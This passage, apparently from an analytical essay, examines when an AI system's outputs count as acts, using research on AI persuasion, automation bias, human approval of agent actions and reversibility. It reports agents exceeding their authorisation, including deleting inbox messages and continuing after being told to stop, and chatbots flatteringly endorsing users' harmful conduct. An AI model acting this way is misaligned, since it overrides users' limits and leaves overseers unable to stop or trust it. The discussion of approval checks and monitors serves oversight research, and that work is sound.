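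Experiments avoid the problem, but only for groups. In the earlier example, the assistant's message raised the cancellation rate from 55% to 60%. If the message never stopped anyone from cancelling, 5 of every 60 cancellations that followed it, or one in twelve, happened because of it, but no one can tell from a log which ones.

### What advising leaves to the hearer

Philosophers disagree about what kind of speech advising is. On the directive account, advice such as "Water your seedlings" resembles a command, except that its authority comes from knowing what is good for the hearer. On the assertive account, advice is a claim that bears on the hearer's decision, such as "watering your seedlings helps them to root". Habgood-Coote (2024), in *Thinking Together*, argues that both accounts wrongly picture an ignorant person deferring to a wiser one. In his view, advising is a kind of joint thinking.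 Adviser and advisee treat the problem as if they shared it, but the problem and the responsibility for solving it remain the advisee's.

Habgood-Coote illustrates the limits of advising with two friends who take turns choosing a restaurant. If it is your turn and your friend talks you through the choices, she is advising you. If she gets bored and announces "Let's go to Root!", she has made the decision herself. In another example, Tariq asks Hannah how to train for a marathon and decides to follow her plan. Hannah then starts phoning him early in the morning, delivering meals and booking his physiotherapy. This might help Tariq, and he could tell her to stop, but Habgood-Coote says she has moved from advising into joint planning.

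Kim (2025), in *How to Guide with Words*, classifies advice as a directive but calls it "hearer-first", meaning that the adviser speaks for the hearer's sake and respects the hearer's autonomy. For Kim, moral advice is an invitation to deliberate about reasons, not a demand for compliance. Kim and Habgood-Coote classify advising differently but agree that the hearer makes the decision.

Grammar is therefore a poor guide for a reviewer. "Cancel tonight, because the fee doubles at midnight" is an imperative, but it gives the passenger a reason she can weigh. "Cancelling is the only sensible option" is a statement, yet it leaves her much less to think about. An assistant that behaves like Hannah is easier to classify, because the bookings it makes to support its own recommendation are direct changes, which the causal test already covers.

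### How far people follow AI advice

These accounts describe what good advice leaves to the hearer, and trials can measure what hearers do with it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial, led by the UK AI Security Institute, of a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the advice group said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

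People didn't seem to become more cautious when more was at stake. The researchers used a language model to rate how consequential, reversible and time-consuming each recommended action was. More than 60% of participants reported following advice even when the stakes were high or very high. Access to a participant's personal details slightly raised the share who reported following the advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%. Following advice on personal problems brought no lasting gain in well-being over chatting about hobbies.

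The trial shows that people often do what a chatbot recommends, but not how many decisions the chatbot changed, so it is weaker evidence of causal efficacy than its headline figure suggests. Participants reported their own behaviour, and some may have misremembered it or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Someone GPT-4o told to see a doctor or update a CV might have done so anyway. The 16-point gap between the groups doesn't measure the effect of the advice, because the chatbot also made suggestions to the control group, though only about hobbies.

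Persuasion experiments can estimate how much an AI system's output changes people's opinions, because their control groups receive no persuasion. They test something stronger than ordinary advice, since the researchers instruct the models to change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while models told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. In one experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. The methods that made models more persuasive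 also tended to make them less accurate.

People can change their opinions without changing what they do, however. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults in two studies whether they would sign a real petition, which required going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

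The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across the first study's 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the effects on opinions and on signatures was only 0.05. In the second study, giving information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it still added 16.2 points. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A reviewer who wants to know whether advice changes what people do therefore has to count actions, because the result of an opinion survey could be misleading.

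AI also seems to be better at persuading people than skilled humans are. In one experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by an average of 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation. The original gifts had still been made, so an influence on someone's thinking can have effects that outlast it.

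The same experiments give reason to doubt that people catch false claims during a conversation. On political issues, the models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to human typing speed and message length, this fell to about 12, and the model did no better than coached champion debaters. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (correlation 0.05).

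Good advice may also fail to improve a person's decision, so a reviewer can't predict the effect of advice from its quality alone. In a trial by Ekanayaka, Tarassenko and colleagues, 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios using either a language model or a source of their choice. On their own, the models identified the right condition in 94.9% of cases, but people who used them did no better than those who relied on traditional methods, according to the University of Oxford.

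People also can't always tell whether advice influenced them. In 2023, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl showed participants ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. The advice shifted their moral judgements even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and most thought they would have judged the same way without it. ChatGPT has changed a great deal since then, but the experiment is still a reason not to rely only on asking users. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a newer experiment by Landes and colleagues, in which people adopted moral advice less often when the AI justified it badly. So people do weigh the reasons they are given, at least when those reasons are visibly poor.

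Some advice mainly strengthens a view that the person already holds. Stanford University (2026) summarised a study in *Science* in which chatbots often endorsed users' behaviour in personal conflicts, even when that behaviour was harmful or illegal. Users became less empathetic and more convinced that they were right, and they still preferred the agreeable AI. Counting changed decisions could miss this effect.

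### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can affect the outcome without recommending anything. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that estimates a loan applicant is likely to default and so charges a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, so the forecast helps cause the default.

In their notation, θ stands for the settings of the bank's model, and D(θ) for the distribution of applicants and outcomes that results when the bank uses that model. In ordinary machine learning, the distribution stays the same whichever model the bank chooses. Here it depends on θ, and Perdomo and colleagues note that readers can think of D(θ) as the result of an intervention, in the same sense as Pearl's do(x). They call a model's average error on the data it brings about its performative risk:

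PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(Z; θ) when Z is drawn from D(θ)

Z is one applicant's details and outcome, and ℓ is the loss, which measures how wrong the forecast was. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average loss on the data that results from using this one. Retraining a stable model on that data would leave it unchanged.

Suppose the bank gives every applicant the same forecast, and the share who default is 0.1 + 0.5 × the forecast. The bank starts with a forecast of 0.10, which matches its past records. It then retrains after each round, using the latest default rate as its next forecast.

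| Round | Forecast | Default rate that follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.175 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 0.1875 | about 0.194 |

The forecast's distance from 0.20 halves each time. The process stops at 0.20, because 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20. The forecasts now match what happens, and an auditor who checks only their accuracy will find nothing wrong. But if the bank had forecast no defaults and set its rates accordingly, only 10% of applicants would have defaulted, so half of the defaults at the stable point exist because of the forecast.

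Stability doesn't guarantee the smallest error either. If the loss is the square of the difference between forecast and outcome, with 1 for a default and 0 for repayment, the stable forecast of 0.20 has an average loss of 0.16. A forecast of zero has an average loss of only 0.10. It is wrong about the default rate, but it leads to fewer defaults, which makes outcomes more predictable. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining can settle on the worst possible model. This happens if the default rate is 0.2 + 0.6 × the forecast. Retraining then leads to a forecast of 0.50, which has an average loss of 0.25, higher than any other forecast.

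Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and outcomes aren't too sensitive to changes in the model. In the bank's case, the number that multiplies the forecast must be below 1. If it were 1.2, each round would push the forecast higher until the bank expected everyone to default. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the guarantee to a broad class of methods that update a model continually. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes methods that slow retraining to prevent large jumps.

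Ortmann calls a statement's effects "reflexive" when they bear on whether the statement is true, as with the bank's forecast, and uses "generic" for effects of any kind. If the assistant tells a passenger that her fare allows cancellation and she cancels, the effect is only generic, because the fare rule was true whether or not she cancelled. When a forecast has reflexive effects, its accuracy can make its influence hard to see, so a reviewer has to vary the forecast to find out how much it affects the outcome.

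The bank example also shows a gap in the defence based on free choice. If a loan officer reads the score and sets the interest rate, the officer makes the informed decision, but the applicant pays the higher rate and may never see the score. If software sets the rate directly from the score, no human decision mediates the effect. The European Court of Justice had to decide in its SCHUFA ruling how to treat a credit score that a lender relies on heavily.

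### When to count advice as causally efficacious

Rashid's criterion needs a rule for advice that falls between an accurate description of a fare and a fabricated publishing contract. The law and the experiments suggest asking how often people follow the advice, whether the hearer could check it, and whether the adviser showed any alternatives. The rule proposed below draws on these sources and is not part of Rashid's account.

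**How often do people follow the advice?** The useful figure is how much the advice changes the share of passengers who do what it suggests. The airline can measure this by withholding the advice at random, as in the earlier example. If it can't run such a test, the share who follow the advice sets an upper limit. If only 4% of passengers do what the assistant suggests, the advice can't be changing more than 4% of their decisions. No principle fixes how large the change must be, but ten percentage points is a reasonable starting point. The petition studies found larger effects after conversations of about seven minutes.

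**Could the hearer check it?** The hearer needs a source independent of the assistant, time to consult it before deciding, and enough knowledge to understand it. A link to the fare rules would usually be enough. The persuasion experiments suggest that people rarely notice false claims unaided, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that a passenger would have noticed the mistake. Following *Field*, advice with a concealed purpose also fails this test, even if every statement in it is true.

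**Did the adviser show alternatives?** These should include doing nothing, where that is possible. Ji warns that people can have many options and still lack a real choice if the system has already presented one as the only realistic future. A better check than the number of options is whether the assistant mentioned those a well-informed friend would have, in enough detail for the passenger to choose one.

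Advice counts as causally efficacious if it makes a substantial difference to what people do and they either couldn't check it or didn't see the alternatives. If it makes a substantial difference but passes both of those checks, the reviewer should record a mediated effect and attribute the change to the hearer. Here are four versions of the airline assistant's advice, with invented figures:

| Advice | Cancel with it / without it | Could she check? | Alternatives shown? | Causally efficacious? |
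|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the fare rule, links to it and lists every option | 60% / 55% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the same, but recommends cancelling and explains why | 75% / 55% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lists every option, but wrongly says the flight won't run, while the airline's status page is down | 90% / 55% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Links to the fare rule, but mentions only cancelling or a £200 change, though a free change exists | 80% / 55% | Yes | No | Yes |

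The recommendation in the second row is the hardest of these to classify. It changes the decisions of one in five passengers, a larger effect than most advertising has, yet under the rule the cancellations still count as the passengers' own. Someone who thinks influence on this scale should count as an act, regardless of what the hearer knew, will want to drop the other two conditions. But then a persuasive doctor who explains every option would be acting on her patients whenever she convinced them.

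The rule covers advice about what the hearer should do herself. A person who approves a system's own tool call is deciding whether to let the system act, which the autonomy criterion covers. When advice goes to one person and the consequences fall on another, the reviewer should ask whether each of them can check the advice and sees alternatives. With the bank's forecast, neither the loan officer nor the applicant can check it or sees alternatives. A forecast of 0.20 instead of zero raises the default rate by ten points. The loan officer sees a single number that past results appear to confirm, and the applicant sees only the interest rate.

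## Autonomy: who chose the means, and who could refuse?

Rashid assesses autonomy by asking whether a system picks the means or only follows a precise instruction. People also use the word to mean that a system acts without anyone's approval. The two often go together, but either can occur without the other, and a reviewer who records a single answer for both will lose track of who decided what.

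A passenger who types "cancel my Friday flight" has chosen the means, but if the software carries out the assistant's call immediately, nobody can stop it. If she has two bookings on Friday and the assistant picks the wrong one, she will find out only after it has been cancelled. If she types "sort out my Friday" instead, the assistant chooses the means. But if it decides to rebook her for Saturday and shows her the plan with a button to approve it, nothing happens unless she agrees.

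Companies' definitions of an AI agent also emphasise different parts of autonomy. Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare several in *Defining AI Agents*. OpenAI's refers to "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which suggests that no person is involved while the system works. Anthropic's refers to models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", which emphasises choosing the means.

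Even an instruction that sounds precise can leave part of the choice to the system. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told a programming agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had chosen the operation, but the agent chose the target, which could have belonged to someone else. A reviewer should therefore note who supplied each detail of a call. If the passenger typed her booking number, the assistant has almost nothing left to choose when it makes a cancellation call.

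### What the scales measure

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely, which Raja Parasuraman and colleagues later refined. A more recent scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel is more useful for language-model agents. They adapted it from the car industry's levels for self-driving vehicles, and it grades how far a system can act without its principal's direction or control.

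| Level | What the system does alone | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0, none | Nothing | Dictates every action |
| A.1, restricted | One automated task | Directly oversees everything else |
| A.2, partial | A range of tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take over |
| A.3, intermediate | Most tasks | Supplies input for critical decisions |
| A.4, high | All tasks, in certain circumstances | Keeps oversight for when those circumstances don't hold |
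| A.5, full | All tasks | Nothing |

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) starts from the user's role instead. It defines autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. In the paper's example, a research agent has the same model, tools and request at all five levels, and only the user's role changes. The user's role can be varied in the same way for the airline assistant.

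| Level | User's role | What happens to the passenger's Friday |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | She makes the plan, and the assistant looks up fares when she asks |
| L2 | Collaborator | They draft a plan together and divide the work, and she can take over any step |
| L3 | Consultant | The assistant leads, but asks whether she would prefer a later flight or a refund |
| L4 | Approver | The assistant picks a Saturday flight and asks her only to confirm it |
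| L5 | Observer | The assistant rebooks her, and she can only read the log or switch it off |

The assistant consults the passenger at both L3 and L4, so the two are easy to confuse. She helps to choose the means at L3, but at L4 the assistant has already chosen them and she can only refuse.

The two scales can rate a narrow system very differently. Suppose the airline's assistant cancels unpaid bookings without supervision, while staff directly oversee everything else it does. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's descriptions would put it at A.1, because it has a single automated task. But for that task its users are observers, the highest level on Feng and colleagues' scale. Feng and colleagues give a similar example of an agent that can only use a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day, which they describe as low agency and high autonomy. The user's role is the better measure for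 judging a particular output, and a reviewer should record it separately for each kind of output. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale is suited to describing the whole system.

Neither scale fully separates choosing the means from needing approval. *TrustX*, a framework for grading the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts Feng and colleagues' levels unchanged. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) partly breaks autonomy down by defining four dimensions of authority, but then combines them into five levels. A reviewer who has only the level can't tell from it who chose the means or who could refuse.

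Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision and not a measure of ability, since a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step. Their proposed test fits this claim badly because it measures how much autonomy an agent could handle. They would run an agent on a set of tasks without help, then add user involvement until it succeeds, and assign the level from the least involvement it needed. An agent that succeeds alone would be L5, but an airline assistant could do that in the laboratory and still need the passenger's "yes" in service. A reviewer who wants to know how much autonomy an agent actually has must look at the harness.

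### Permission given in advance

A person can authorise a system's actions in advance without approving any of them individually. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls the record of such an authorisation a mandate. It covers what the system may do on the principal's behalf, including the goals, scope, duration and limits. The principal must grant the mandate themselves and be able to revoke it.

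Setting a thermostat is enough to give it a mandate. Whoever sets it to 19 degrees gives it a task and can change or clear the setting at any time. The heating comes on because of that person's act. Ferreira contrasts this with a setting that only adjusts a service someone else designed. A passenger who sorts search results by price, for instance, has delegated nothing. On Ferreira's account, the thermostat has a mandate but isn't an agent, because it doesn't weigh or select anything.

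Ferreira reserves "autonomous" for agents over which nobody holds a mandate. By his definition, a self-driving car is "delegated" if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, however little help it needs on the road. This third meaning of autonomy does not apply to Rashid's criterion, which concerns systems that people have put to work.

An AI agent's mandate needs more detail than a thermostat's temperature setting. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that an authorisation should be explicit, specific to a task and revocable, and that permission for one task shouldn't become general permission to act inside an account. Revoking the authorisation should also stop any automated steps still waiting to run. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, has long had similar requirements. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that a principal's right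 of control presupposes the ability to assess the agent's performance, give instructions and end the agent's authority.

More than one party may set the limits. On Ferreira's account, an agent may then do only what every party with a binding limit allows. If the passenger permits cancelling or rebooking for up to £200, and the airline lets its assistant cancel her class of ticket but not rebook it, the assistant may only cancel. When one agent passes a task to another, the second can't receive more authority than the first had.

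*Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design for proving which agent made a request, shows how a log could separate the two questions. The user signs a mandate that lists the permitted actions, the actions that need fresh approval and an expiry date. Each request from the agent can carry two marks, one showing that the agent was acting within its mandate and the other showing that a human approved this specific action. A request with only the first mark was permitted in advance, but no human reviewed it.

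The weak point of any mandate is its interpretation. Ferreira's example is "take care of my travel", which a system might turn into standing tasks, a spending cap and a ban on unconfirmed bookings. That interpretation can differ from what the principal meant from the start. Anthropic met the same difficulty when it used a language model to check its programming agent's commands automatically. The check let through 17% of 52 real commands that went beyond what users had authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the command as authorised. A user who says "Clean up the PR", for example, is asking for a tidier set of proposed code changes and hasn't mentioned overwriting the project's history. The sample is small, but it suggests that recognising a risky action is easier than working out whether somebody agreed to it.

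### When approval is a decision

A confirmation step gives a person the power to refuse only if she uses it with some attention. The largest body of evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which by default used to ask users to approve each command and file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), which introduced the automated check in March, reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

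An approval rate alone can't show whether a reviewer is paying attention. If 3% of requests deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of all requests, but so would someone who refused 3% at random. To tell the two apart, researchers have to plant requests that a careful reviewer would refuse and count how many are approved.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous permission request, using 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, so using both together would still have let 110 through.

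These testers were working in an environment built for the study and not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for its own replacement for the prompts. None of this seems enough to make 13.6% reassuring, but the figure may not carry over to other kinds of approval.

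People review an agent's plans more closely than its individual permission requests. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those plans were probably rejected because the user wanted a better one, not because they were dangerous. Still, plans come up less often than commands and show what the agent intends to do, so the person reviewing a plan helps choose the means.

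In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people with no software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the tasks. A third group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

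Participants who decided on every action approved 94% of the necessary ones and 40% of the excessive ones, so they were clearly not approving at random. Approval rates varied with the action, from 21% for a public post about the user's travels to 88% for a phone call to confirm the flight. The call exceeded the task, but many people may have welcomed it, so not every approval of an excessive action was a mistake.

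Standing rules did worse, and 60% of the excessive actions went ahead. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and they approved 67% of the requests that followed. A person had explicitly approved nine in ten of the excessive actions that went ahead in this group. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so asking users whether they feel in charge would not have revealed the difference. Yan added some of the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, and the day was a simulation with nothing real at stake, so the result is better evidence that rules can fail to protect people than of how often they will.

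As a simple measure, a reviewer can subtract the approval rate for requests that should fail from the rate for requests that should pass. This measure is a suggestion and comes from neither study. Somebody who approves everything has a gap of zero. For Yan's participants who saw every action, the gap was 54 percentage points. For Claude Code, the approval rate was 97% in ordinary use and 86% for the planted commands shown to testers, a gap of about 11 points. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different people.

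### When the suggestion looks well supported

Careful approvers can still go wrong because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own better judgement. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right and the system was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer only 64.6% of the time.

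Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support in the sources for the system's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source supported it. The groups are small, and the physicians judged the support themselves, so harder questions might explain part of the difference. A confirmation screen that gives a persuasive reason for an action may have a similar effect. If the assistant tells the passenger that the airline's rules require her to cancel, and quotes a real rule that doesn't apply to her, her "yes" is weaker evidence of a decision than it appears.

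Published rates of automation bias are hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied pathologists who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with AI help. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. The 560 assessments include all those in which the advice was right and so couldn't cause this error. The physicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23 of 736 decisions, or 3%, but in about 35% of the decisions where they were initially right and the advice was wrong. A reviewer needs the rate for this smaller group to judge whether an approver would stop a bad call.

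### Watching instead of approving

Many users eventually stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong.

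That is a reasonable way to supervise work that somebody can correct later, but interrupting a call isn't the same as refusing it, because the call may already have run. An interruption can also fail. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

The same study estimated that 73% of the tool calls made through Anthropic's public interface had a human in the loop in some way. The share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex, where the system had more to decide. Claude itself made these classifications, without access to any review in customers' own software. Even an exact figure would not show how many bad calls the people involved would have stopped.

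*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that the level of oversight varied with factors including risk, trust and time pressure. It concludes that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A system that treats 50 hurried clicks as evidence of what the user wants could therefore end up acting on a standing mandate based only on the user's tiredness.

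In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. The check doesn't count as someone who could refuse, because it is part of the harness and so belongs to the system under review. A call it approves has had no human approval. The change therefore gave the system more autonomy on this criterion, which identifies where a decision was made and doesn't measure danger. The change may also have made the system safer. In sessions that Anthropic's safety monitoring had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings and a model graded the harm, so the check may not account for the whole difference.

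A reviewer should count an approval as a person's decision only if she knew what would change before it changed, and could say no without giving up the whole task. There should also be some evidence that people in her position do refuse bad requests. An airline whose staff confirm the assistant's cancellations could test this by planting requests with the wrong passenger's name in a practice queue. If staff approve 99% of the correct requests and 92% of the wrong ones, their approval barely depends on whether a request is correct, and the reviewer should record that the assistant acts without effective approval. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that an agent needing one simple approval to earn money poses much the same risk as an agent that needs none.

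The passenger is in a better position than those staff because she sees one plainly worded request about her own trip and knows whether she wants to fly.

### Harm without discretion

Some harmful acts involve no choice by the system, which is a reason to doubt that autonomy belongs among the criteria. Suppose the airline's software has a fixed rule that releases the onward seat of any passenger who misses a first flight. One evening, a faulty data feed marks all 300 passengers on a delayed plane as absent, and the software releases 300 seats within a minute. It made no choice because the rule specified exactly what to do. If an act requires the system to choose the means, then releasing those seats was not an act, despite the damage it caused.

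The objection also applies to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's remark that agents which merely carry out predefined workflows "may require minimal oversight". That might be true of a workflow that sends reminders, but oversight of one that can release 300 seats should depend on what it can change, however little it decides. Their framework allows for this because it grades efficacy separately, but a regulator who used the autonomy scale alone would misjudge how much oversight such a workflow needs.

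Asking about choice and approval separately removes part of the difficulty. The rule chose nothing, but nobody could refuse the releases. A reviewer who asks only Rashid's question records "no". Asking about approval as well would show that 300 changes went through without a person seeing any of them.

The better reply is that autonomy has more to do with who answers for an act than with whether one took place. Ferreira calls a device like the thermostat "triggered" because its setting fixes in advance whether, when and how it will respond. When a system acts under a mandate, the principal is responsible for what it does, and where nobody holds a mandate, the system's owner is responsible. In the airline's case, the airline is responsible either way. It adopted the rule and runs the software, and nobody else's choice came between the rule and the loss of the seats, though the supplier of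 the faulty data may have to answer for the data.

Responsibility is harder to trace when the system picks the means. If the passenger asks the assistant to sort out her Friday and it cancels a flight she needed, she authorised the goal, the airline supplied the tools and the model chose to cancel. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents. The developers raised unclear accountability for agents' actions as one of the risks, and eight mentioned agents breaking the policies meant to limit them. One developer had replaced a fixed keyword search with an agent that wrote its own database queries, which handled more kinds of request but at "a cost of repeatability". Investigators can rerun the seat-release rule on the same data and get the same mistake. They may not be able to reproduce the assistant's mistake this way, which makes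 it harder to show whose decision led to the loss.

Autonomy matters for more than blame, because discretion also changes what is likely to go wrong. A developer can test a fixed rule against every kind of input she can think of, but if the rule is wrong, it gives the wrong result in every case it applies to. An assistant with some freedom to choose may err in ways nobody anticipated, but it might also notice that 300 people are unlikely to miss the same flight and ask someone before releasing their seats. So low autonomy can't stop an output from counting as an act, whatever weight autonomy carries alongside the other three criteria.

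## Irreversibility: what can be undone, by whom and until when?

The harm the airline did by releasing 300 seats depends on what happened next. If staff noticed within a minute, they could give every seat back. If the airline had already sold 40 of them, it could only offer 40 passengers a later flight or some money. Rashid asks whether an output's results would be hard to undo. His paper ends by listing repair, along with authorisation and accountability, among the practices that keep AI systems governable. Undoing an act limits the damage, even though the act still took place. To answer Rashid's question, a reviewer has to find out who could undo the change, how long they had and what it would cost them.

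### Returning to the earlier state

Automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions, has an exact definition of a reversible action. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining ActionReversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, treat a state as the set of facts that are true at one moment. An action can run only when certain facts hold, and it makes some facts true and others false. If the action a runs in state s, the result is a new state, a[s]. The action is uniformly reversible over a set of states S if one fixed sequence of further actions, π, always leads back:

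π[a[s]] = s for every state s in S where a can run

Suppose the assistant sets a passenger's seat preference to "aisle". If the preference was "window" before, setting it back to "window" undoes the change. If it was already "aisle", the same step leaves her with the wrong preference. The change is reversible from either starting point, but no single sequence of steps works for both, so it isn't uniformly reversible. Whoever undoes it has to know what the preference was, so a log that records only the new value isn't enough.

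Reversibility also depends on the choice of S. A cancellation may be reversible whenever the flight still has empty seats but not when it is full, so a claim that an airline's cancellations are reversible is incomplete unless it specifies in which states.

The definition also ignores cost. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) include it in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, using the example of a shopping agent that has placed an order and needs to get the item back in its cart. Each step costs one unit, except returning a shipped item, which costs ten. Before the order ships, the agent can cancel, search again and add the item to the cart, for a total of 3. After it ships, the agent has to return the item instead of cancelling, which raises the total to 12.

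Those costs assume that everything goes well. Adding an item to the cart can fail, which sends the agent back to searching, and this could happen any number of times. The agent will eventually succeed unless the step fails every time, but its worst-case cost has no limit. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent ask a human before taking an action unless the worst-case cost of reversing it has an acceptable limit. By that rule, the agent could add an item to the cart without asking, since one step always reverses that, but it would need to ask before placing the order.

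### Changes that someone can make good but not undo

Many effects cannot be undone exactly, but someone can still put things right to an acceptable degree. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) study what happens when a user changes her mind while an agent is halfway through a task. They sort the agent's actions into four classes, and one class is for actions whose effects can be acceptably repaired but not exactly undone.

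| Class | What it means | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Doesn't modify the outside world | Reading a file, querying a database |
| Reversible | Has an exact inverse | Creating a file, which deleting it undoes |
| Compensable | Has no exact inverse, but a further action leads to an acceptable state | Booking a ticket, then cancelling for a fee |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Deleting unique data without a backup |

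The name of the first class can mislead. In computing, an operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Cancelling a booking is idempotent because a second cancellation changes nothing further, but the first one takes away the passenger's seat. Zhai and colleagues' formula for the class expresses only idempotence in this weaker sense, but their wording requires that the action change nothing, and a reviewer should follow the wording.

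They also define a reversibility ratio for a task:

ρ = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) ÷ all tools available for the task

An airline assistant that can look up bookings, read fare rules, change seat preferences and cancel for a fee has a ratio ρ of 3/4, because only cancellations are hard to reverse. A deployment review can use the ratio because it is available before the agent starts work, but it counts tools, not calls. If the assistant makes 100 calls in a morning and 60 are cancellations, only 40% of its calls were easy to reverse. Zhai and colleagues infer that a run of n actions will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ) × n that are hard to reverse. That holds only if the agent uses its hard-to-reverse tools at least in proportion to their number.

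Their central claim is that an agent's flexibility "is bounded by its reversibility". Even a more capable model can't recall a settled payment, so the only remedy is to change the tools, for instance by adding a way to compensate. They also tested a method that rolls an agent back to just before the earliest hard-to-undo action that conflicts with the user's new wishes. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, it matched the quality of starting from scratch and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. The simulated tools came with their classes already assigned, so the experiment shows the value of correct classes but doesn't test how easy they are to assign.

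### How much of the future an action closes off

A yes-or-no definition of reversibility treats breaking one vase and breaking a hundred as equally bad, since neither can be undone. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposed a graded measure instead. To discourage needless damage by agents that learn from rewards, the method reduces the reward according to how many possible futures an action has ruled out.

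Let R(x; y) be 1 if the agent can get from state x to state y and 0 if it can't. The relative reachability penalty compares the current state with a baseline, such as the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing:

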